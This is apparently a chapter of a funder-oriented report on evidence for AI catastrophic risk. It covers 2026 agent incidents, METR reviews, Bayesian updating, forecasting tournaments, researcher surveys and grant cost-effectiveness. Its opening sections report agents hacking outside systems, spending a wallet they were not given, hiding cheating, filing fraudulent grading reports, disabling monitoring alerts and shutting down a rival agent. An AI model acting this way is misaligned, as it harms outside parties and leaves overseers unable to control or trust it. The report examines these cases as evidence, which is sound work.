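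Larger collections can have the same weakness. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents related to scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X, or about one per 260. People are more likely to share a conversation in which something strange happened, so that rate may not hold for conversations in general. The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold in six months, but people were also using agents more. The count shows that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is.

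### The incidents of 2026

According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was evaluating had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. While working on a cybersecurity test, the agents communicated secretly through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent firms published in August.

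By 16 October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, gives details of several:

- A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around the site's access controls. Its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical.
- A model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".
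- A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI has also found agents weakening its internal monitoring and has no satisfying explanation for this.

These cases are better evidence than the blackmail study because the websites and the money were real and nobody had scripted the events. But most known cases come from training and testing inside a company, where models may have had unusual freedom or unusual pressure to succeed. The number of cases is also uncertain. OpenAI learned of three of the four incidents it added in October only months after they happened. It confirmed another, in which a swarm of agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the industry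 has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

OpenAI's training plausibly caused some of this behaviour by rewarding it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when an automated grader misses cheating, it gives the model full marks, which makes cheating more likely next time. In the hospital case, the grader did not consistently flag the intrusion. OpenAI has since improved its grading and blocked access to the live internet during training and evaluation. If poor grading was the main cause, better grading might solve much of the problem. But in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

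Anthropic's models have also attacked outside systems. According to a critic whose complaints appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the cause was misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, then retreated from that claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Both explanations could be true, because a badly configured test may give an agent the opportunity to attack an outside system but does not explain why the agent takes it.

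### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Despite the incidents, Anthropic and its outside reviewers thought its current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which Holden Karnofsky co-authored, rated the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", partly because of behaviour in tests. In one test, its Mythos 5 model shut down a competing agent, ITmedia reports in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

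Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from a misaligned model. In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

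The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's reason for rating the risk low matters more to a funder than the rating itself. Limited capability protects people only until models become more capable, which is happening fast, whereas alignment training might continue to work in stronger models. In November, METR again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A companion study estimated, very roughly, that Anthropic's AI development was moving twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot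 check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones explains in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A sceptic can fairly cite METR's reviews against the claim that current models are already likely to cause a catastrophe, but the reviews offer little support for cutting a grant meant to make stronger models safe.

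### How far one result should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. That amount depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the risk is real divided by the probability of seeing it if the risk is not real.

new probability = (old probability × ratio) ÷ (old probability × ratio + 1 − old probability)

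Suppose a funder starts with a 5% probability that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe unless people do more to prevent it. The ratios below are invented:

- If the result is three times likelier when the risk is real, the new probability is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%.
- If the result is only 1.2 times likelier, the new probability is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.95), or about 6%.

If nothing else changes, the first result almost triples the expected value of a grant that removes a fixed share of the risk, while the second raises it by less than a fifth.

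People who accept every fact about an incident can therefore still disagree about how much danger it indicates. Suppose there are 200 possible worlds, ten of which are heading for catastrophe. Two analysts agree that something like the Hugging Face hack would happen in six of those ten. One thinks it would happen in only 38 of the 190 safe worlds, because a reasonably aligned model would have stopped. For her, six of the 44 worlds with a hack are dangerous, or 14%. The other thinks careless testing would produce such a hack in 95 of the safe worlds, so for him six of the 101 worlds with a hack are dangerous, or 6%. More detail about the hack itself would not settle their disagreement, which is about how often alarming incidents happen in safe worlds.

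Christiano and the Breakthrough Journal essayists have a similar disagreement. Christiano thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, though the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. The essayists see little evidence of volition in the same events. An experiment that recreated the conditions of the hack, but with better grading and no reward for cheating, could help. The careless-testing explanation would gain support if the behaviour disappeared and become much less convincing if it persisted.

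Treating each incident as independent evidence can produce absurd results. If each of OpenAI's 19 cases had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and all were independent, together they would raise a funder's estimate from 5% to 63%. But the cases come from one company, mostly from the same two months, and several may share a cause. Once a funder has taken account of one agent that learned to cheat because of bad grading, a second agent from the same training adds little evidence.

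The rule applies to reassuring results too. Suppose a model would pass a safety test 95% of the time if the risk is not real and 30% of the time if it is. A pass then lowers the estimated probability that the risk is real from 5% to 1.6%. If dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well, they might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would lower the estimate only to 4.7%. Funding work to make tests harder to recognise can therefore be more useful than funding more runs of the old ones.

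### How much evidence to demand before acting

Like Google DeepMind's researchers, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with advisers nominated by 29 nations, calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that people cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little also carries risks.

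Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about waiting for evidence. They argue that governments that set a very high standard of evidence will systematically neglect risks whose harms are harder to document. They point out that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 called for more evidence to delay regulation. They want regulators to start by making AI risks easier to identify and study, and set out 15 goals for doing so.

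The tobacco industry's history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof while controlling the data, but a weaker reason to believe in any particular AI risk. By 1965, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and the industry was disputing the cause of deaths that had happened. Nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe, and many feared technologies have turned out to be manageable.

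Funders also have serious reasons to wait. Early grants may fund research on the wrong problem, and early laws may protect established companies or entrench poor methods. A foundation that keeps its money can spend it later, when it knows more. The value of waiting depends on how long the delay lasts compared with the time left to act.

Suppose a funder thinks misaligned goals and scattered accidents are equally likely to be the main danger, and money spent on the wrong one achieves nothing. If it chooses now, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it waits two years for experiments to settle the question, it will certainly be right, but the research will have less time to help. If dangerous systems are 20 years away, 90% of that time remains after the delay, so waiting is better. If they are three years away, only a third remains, so choosing now is better.

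Waiting works in this example only if somebody pays for the experiments, so the case for delay supports spending some money now on research that could distinguish between the two dangers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also gives priority to producing evidence. She writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their data as they can so that other scientists can judge the conclusions.

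The standard of evidence should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary research grant wastes the donor's money and some researchers' time. A law that halts AI development could delay useful medicines for everyone, so it needs stronger evidence. A funder can reasonably pay for safety tests even when the evidence is too weak to justify such a law, provided the funder requires grantees to publish their results where the AI companies allow it.

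## Using probability estimates from experts and forecasters

Bayes' rule shows how much to change a probability, but a funder still needs a starting probability. No asteroid impact has destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers can calculate the probability of one by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed to the rare large ones. Nobody can do the same for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no past event is similar enough to base an estimate on and that no reliable theory can make up for this lack of evidence.

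Funders therefore have to rely on judgement, either by dividing the question into premises, as Carlsmith did, or by collecting estimates from many people who have thought about it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to collect such estimates, in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the participants argued and forecast again. Most of them spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

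The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for all questions about the years after 2030. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. This was meant to reward honest estimates, because if everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, a participant's own honest estimate is the best guess at their answer. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

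The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, mostly from an account of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Cause | Over 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI (experts) | 12% | 3% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens (superforecasters) | 0.8% | 0.01% |
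| Natural pathogens (superforecasters) | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause (experts) | 20% | 6% |
| Any cause (superforecasters) | 9% | 1% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey run after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that open discussion of engineered pandemics might spread dangerous information. Only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions.

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A funder who gives extinction special weight will therefore rank the two risks differently from one who cares mainly about large death tolls.

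The experts' estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. People who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Part of the gap on AI may therefore reflect how the two groups think about extinction in general, rather than the experts' knowledge of AI.

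Despite the low probability estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

### Why the two groups did not converge

Four months of argument changed few minds. Sceptics said it would be hard to kill everyone, including people in very remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. They also expected people to fight back and to keep AI away from critical systems. Those who were more worried replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need to survive, and that it might need to succeed only once.

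*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

The experts were also an unusual group, about 42% of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been more worried about extinction than their colleagues.

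Different views about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. But a superforecaster who has since become nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 should, by the same reasoning, now give an estimate much closer to 1% than to 0.2%.

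The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller study, run in April and May 2023, in which the institute looked for the source of the disagreement. The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11, mostly superforecasters, who were not. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers selected people who strongly disagreed, so the 20% is not a typical expert's estimate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find the concerned participants.

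Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought it would be harder for an AI to kill everyone and expected society to respond better. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

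Participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two camps. A funder therefore has little reason to delay a decision in the hope that they will soon agree.

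One commenter claimed that a long argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That is a fair reason to lower a very high estimate, but how much weight it deserves depends on how good those people are at forecasting AI.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI, the experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

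The experts did better on AI partly because they generally expected technology to advance faster. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters did on cheap green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Both groups were far too optimistic about these two technologies, but the superforecasters were closer to the truth. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

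These results are good evidence that the superforecasters were too cautious about AI capabilities, but they provide little evidence about extinction risk. Participants with better short-term scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who must use these numbers to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because earlier research found that domain experts forecast less well. The 2025 results do not support that preference on questions about AI.

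### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people but get much less thought from each. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Randomly chosen groups estimated the probability of one of these outcomes:

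- Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2%.
- The same happens within the next 100 years: median 5%, mean 14.4%.
- Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome: median 10%, mean 19.4%.

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, perhaps because the wording brought a particular story to mind. Other changes of wording have had far larger effects. In a survey of college graduates that ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question gave examples of very unlikely events with their odds. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them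 is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

The low response rate is another weakness. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If none of the people who ignored the survey would have given such a high probability, the true share would be 6% to 8%. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting worried researchers, and their checks found no sign of a large bias, so the true share is probably much closer to the reported figures. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object to the framing of the questions and to the survey's links with effective altruism.

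A larger survey gives a different impression because it asked a different question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, instead of asking for a probability. The team concluded in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the existential threat was not the main concern. This is compatible with the earlier survey, since someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. A funder can cite the UCL survey against the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but not as evidence that they think it impossible.

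In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it.

More recent estimates are no closer together. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the online forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, including about three percentage points from AI. The AI figure matches the tournament experts' 3%, but some of the same people may have contributed to both estimates.

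The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, in mid-2026, the institute asked panellists how likely a catastrophe was to kill more than 10% of the world's population, and how likely AI was to cause one directly (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). These questions are close enough to the tournament's for a funder to check whether a group's views have changed since 2022. Wording has caused trouble here too. The institute corrected an early report after critics noticed a problem with a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

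### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but still think governments should ignore its estimates of extinction risk. In their written explanations, the participants speculated about what a superintelligent AI might do but gave no quantitative models of how likely it was to do so. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

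A forecaster's record does little to show whether their estimates of rare risks are accurate, because it consists mainly of ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold, yet showing reliably that the other was better would take around 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule. Under the same rule, a forecaster who gives a zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

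Their objection is partly political. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They accept that forecasts may be useful to private decision makers. The objection is therefore much weaker against a foundation's research grants, which don't restrict anyone's freedom.

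One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Another raised a problem that affects funders more directly, which is that a forecast of extinction by 2100 already reflects what the forecaster expects people to do to prevent it. If she gives 1% because she expects donors to fund a great deal of safety research, a donor who treats the 1% as a reason to stop funding it has misunderstood the forecast. A funder needs to know how likely extinction would be without its grants, and neither the tournament nor the surveys asked that.

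Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that experts can't estimate the probability of a harm nobody has thought of, and that nobody has yet thought of many of the possible harms from frontier AI. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know how to recognise and record liver damage. Analysts who work from a list of known harms will leave out the others, and they tend to assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones.

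One proposed method is to have a team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The method may also reduce exaggerated fears, because an implausible story is harder to believe once someone has to supply the details.

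This difficulty affects the tournament's figures less than it affects a list of scenarios. "Fewer than 5,000 people remain" describes an outcome without specifying a cause, so a forecaster can include some probability for causes nobody has imagined. But nobody knows how much to include, and forecasters who reason only from familiar scenarios will probably include too little.

### The probability implied by a budget

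Refusing to state a probability does not avoid the problem, because a funder's choice of grants can imply one. Suppose a $10 million AI grant would remove two parts in 100,000 of the risk of human extinction. If extinction were otherwise certain, the grant would save 160,000 lives in expectation. The invented malaria grant from the first section saves 2,000 lives for the same money, or 1.25% as many. A funder that compares the two by expected lives saved and chooses malaria is therefore acting as if the risk of extinction were below 1.25%.

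A funder's budget does not show exactly how likely it thinks a risk is, because a funder that declines a grant may doubt that the grant would work, or may have a duty to spend its money on health. Stating a probability lets colleagues see the real reason. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by Molly Hickman of Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable. This accountability works well for forecasts of AI progress but hardly at all for forecasts of extinction.

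A doctoral researcher whom Marcus quoted in his newsletter recommends finding the threshold at which a decision would change before trying to estimate the risk. For this grant the threshold is 1.25%, so experts who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 50% do not need to settle the matter.

### Combining 3% and 0.38%

The tournament's two medians fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the decision depends on how the funder combines them.

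| Estimate of the risk | Probability | Lives saved by the AI grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 3% | 4,800 | AI |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.38% | about 600 | Malaria |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.69% | about 2,700 | AI |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.07% | about 1,700 | Malaria |
| Range | 0.38% to 3% | about 600 to 4,800 | Undecided |

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two probabilities. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the funder converts each probability to odds, so a 3% risk becomes 1 to 32.3 and a 0.38% risk becomes 1 to 262. The square root of 32.3 × 262 is 92, and odds of 1 to 92 equal a probability of 1.07%.

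The geometric mean suits several noisy estimates of the same quantity because it stops the highest one from dominating. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that arithmetic means mislead when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. In the comments, Bates accepts that there is also a reasonable case for arithmetic means.

That case is strong in terms of expected value. If a funder thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right, the grant's expected benefit is about 2,700 lives saved, the average of 4,800 on the experts' estimates and about 600 on the superforecasters'. The lower figure may well be the true one, but the higher figure accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the expected benefit.

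The choice between medians and means also matters within each group. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean answer to the first question was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

A range avoids false precision, but to choose a grant the funder still has to decide how far to trust each group. With a weighted arithmetic mean, the AI grant is better if the experts' 3% gets at least a third of the weight. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a good reason to give the experts that much, but the experts' high dropout rate and ties to effective altruism are reasons not to give them much more than half.

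## Calculating the value of a grant that reduces risk

The 1.25% threshold in the previous section is based on the assumption that the AI grant would remove two parts in 100,000 of the risk. Doubling this relative risk reduction would halve the threshold. Nobody has measured the relative risk reduction for any AI grant.

### The example grant

Three numbers give the value of a grant that reduces the risk of extinction:

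expected lives saved = people at stake × probability of catastrophe × relative risk reduction

Suppose a $10 million grant removes 0.01% of the risk, or one part in 10,000, and 8 billion people are at stake. The table uses the two medians from the forecasting tournament, 3% and 0.38%, and then repeats the calculation for a grant that removes a hundredth as much risk.

| Relative risk reduction | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 0.38% |
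|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 24,000 lives, about $420 each | About 3,000 lives, $3,300 each |
| 0.0001% | 240 lives, about $42,000 each | About 30 lives, $330,000 each |

For comparison, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates the cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for malaria nets. The AI grant is about ten times as cost-effective as these programmes in the best case and about 70 times less cost-effective in the worst. These health programmes are only part of what a donor could fund. *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows that GiveWell directed $427 million that year, 71% of it to other programmes.

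Using the superforecasters' risk estimate instead of the experts' raises the cost per life saved about eightfold, while using the lower figure for relative risk reduction raises it a hundredfold. The hypothetical malaria grant saves a life for $5,000. The AI grant is better than that if it removes more than one part in 120,000 of the experts' 3% risk, or one part in 15,000 of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk. A funder can therefore accept the experts' estimate and still reject the grant if they expect it to remove a smaller share of the risk.

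Applicants sometimes confuse a relative reduction with an absolute one. Removing 0.01% of a 3% risk lowers it by 0.0003 percentage points. Lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, 33 times as many. The comparison with GiveWell slightly favours the AI grant because it counts lives rather than years of life, and a young child saved from malaria has more years left than the average person alive today.

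### Estimating the relative risk reduction

A funder can estimate a grant's relative risk reduction from its share of the whole field's spending. Coefficient Giving alone expects to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, so suppose the field spends $10 billion over ten years and removes 10% of the risk. A $10 million grant is a thousandth of that spending, so its share of the reduction is a thousandth of 10%, or 0.01%, the figure in the example.

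That figure is an average, and new money may reduce risk by less if the best projects already have funding. If it reduces risk by a tenth as much, the estimate falls to 0.001%. If the whole field also removes only 1% of the risk, the estimate falls to 0.0001%. Both changes are plausible, so the hundredfold cut in the table is not an extreme case.

A funder can also start the estimate from the project itself. Suppose the research has a 10% chance of producing a safety method that works. If it does, there is a 10% chance that developers adopt the method and would otherwise have had nothing as good. The method would then remove 0.1% of the risk. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction of 0.001% of the risk. All three inputs are guesses, but a sceptic can at least say which one they think is too high.

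Many funders count intermediate outputs, such as researchers trained, methods adopted by developers or laws passed. A fellowship could compare the careers of applicants just above and just below its cut-off to see how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. The funder must still guess how much risk each extra researcher removes.

Comparing proposals with a benchmark project avoids part of this problem. If a training programme such as MATS could use another $10 million well, a new proposal should look like a better use of that money. This comparison helps a funder rank AI grants, but not choose between AI and malaria. The benchmark also stops being useful once another donor has fully funded the programme.

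Funders rely on expert judgement for much of the rest of the calculation. They can ask several grantmakers how many grants of one kind they would trade for one of another, then put the answers on a common scale. Inconsistent answers reveal careless thinking. Agreement among grantmakers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they often share assumptions.

### Allowing for harm

The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that a grant increases the risk. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that compares causes, included this possibility in 12 invented scenarios for a $100 million project. Each scenario specifies the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the sizes of the possible harm and benefit.

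In two scenarios, the project has a 90% chance of having an effect and, if it succeeds, reduces risk by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion. The expected reduction per $1 billion is 0.032 percentage points if 90% of the effects are good and 0.015 if 55% are.

In the nine scenarios that Rethink Priorities considered at least possible, $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.002 to 0.072 percentage points. The example grant's reduction per $1 billion is 0.03 points if the risk is 3% and 0.004 if it is 0.38%, both within that range. After the hundredfold cut, both are far below it. Rethink Priorities chose its scenarios partly by looking at earlier estimates from effective altruists, so the fact that the uncut figures fall within the range shows that the example is typical of opinion in that community, which may be too optimistic.

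Rethink Priorities also compared the scenarios with other causes, counting the people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. Risk reduction was at least ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets if each $1 billion cut the risk by more than about 0.015 percentage points. However, using its own estimates of how much hens can suffer, Rethink Priorities found that campaigns against cages did more good per dollar than risk reduction did in any of the nine scenarios. A funder who cares about animals therefore cannot conclude that reducing AI risk is the best use of the money just because it does better than malaria nets.

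### The last dollar

A foundation that plans to spend its whole fortune must compare each grant with what the same money could achieve later. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra described how Open Philanthropy was trying to estimate the value of its "last dollar", meaning the good that dollar could do after the foundation had funded all its better opportunities. A foundation should fund a proposal now if it would do more good per dollar than the last dollar, and otherwise keep the money.

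The staff wanted a benchmark program that could use billions of dollars, so they looked at research to speed up the response to new pathogens. They estimated that this research would cost about $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, $20 billion would lower the risk of losing the world by 0.01 percentage points. Cotra considered the estimate conservative and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

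The example grant costs the equivalent of $3.3 trillion per world saved at a 3% risk and $26 trillion at 0.38%. Both figures are much better than the benchmark. The hundredfold cut raises them to about $330 trillion and $2,600 trillion, and the foundation should reject the grant in both cases.

The benchmark is fairly expensive if only living people count. Dividing $200 trillion by 8 billion people gives $25,000 per life, about five times the cost of saving a life from malaria. Open Philanthropy could still prefer grants that meet the benchmark because part of its budget was meant to protect future generations. The right benchmark also changes with the money available. If Anthropic's founders and employees give as much as they have pledged, funders will move on to less cost-effective grants.

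A funder should compare a grant with other uses of the money, even when the grant's benefits are worth more than it costs. Someone who values a life at $5,000 would gain from a grant that saves lives at $4,900 each, but should still turn it down if the same money could save them at $420 each.

### Counting only people alive now

The example grant uses a population of 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive today. But the tournament's probabilities cover the period to 2100, and many of those people will have died of other causes by then. The tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 were 1.1% among experts and 0.03% among superforecasters. If the grant removes 0.01% of that risk, it saves lives at about $1,100 each on the experts' estimate and $42,000 on the superforecasters'. A funder who cares only about people alive today therefore depends much more on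 the experts being right.

Governments use a more generous standard, cost-benefit analysis. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this standard justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks even if future generations do not matter. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley assume that such an event would kill at least 5 billion of 9 billion people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

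AI accounts for more than half of that 1%, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. But a government does not need an accurate estimate if the benefits are much larger than the costs. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, which is about 2,000 times what it costs GiveWell's programmes to save one.

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so about 1,000 of the 24,000 lives in the example are American. At the agencies' value of $10 million per life, these are worth about $10 billion. In the worst case in the table, the grant saves 1.3 American lives in expectation, worth about $13 million, which is still more than the grant costs. The same grant can therefore be a poor choice for a donor who could fund malaria nets but an acceptable one for a US agency, unless the agency has cheaper ways to protect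 Americans.

### Counting future generations

Longtermists give great weight to the people who could live after us. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the long-run effects of our actions usually matter most, because the future could contain far more people than are alive today. Extinction would end the lives of the 8 billion people alive now and prevent all future lives.

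Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, with 10 billion people living in each century for 100 years, which makes 100 trillion future lives. The example grant lowers the risk of extinction by three in a million, so it saves 300 million lives in expectation, at about three cents each. Even in the worst case in the table, the cost is $26 per life. The uncertainty about relative risk reduction no longer changes the result of the comparison with malaria, provided the grant does more good than harm.

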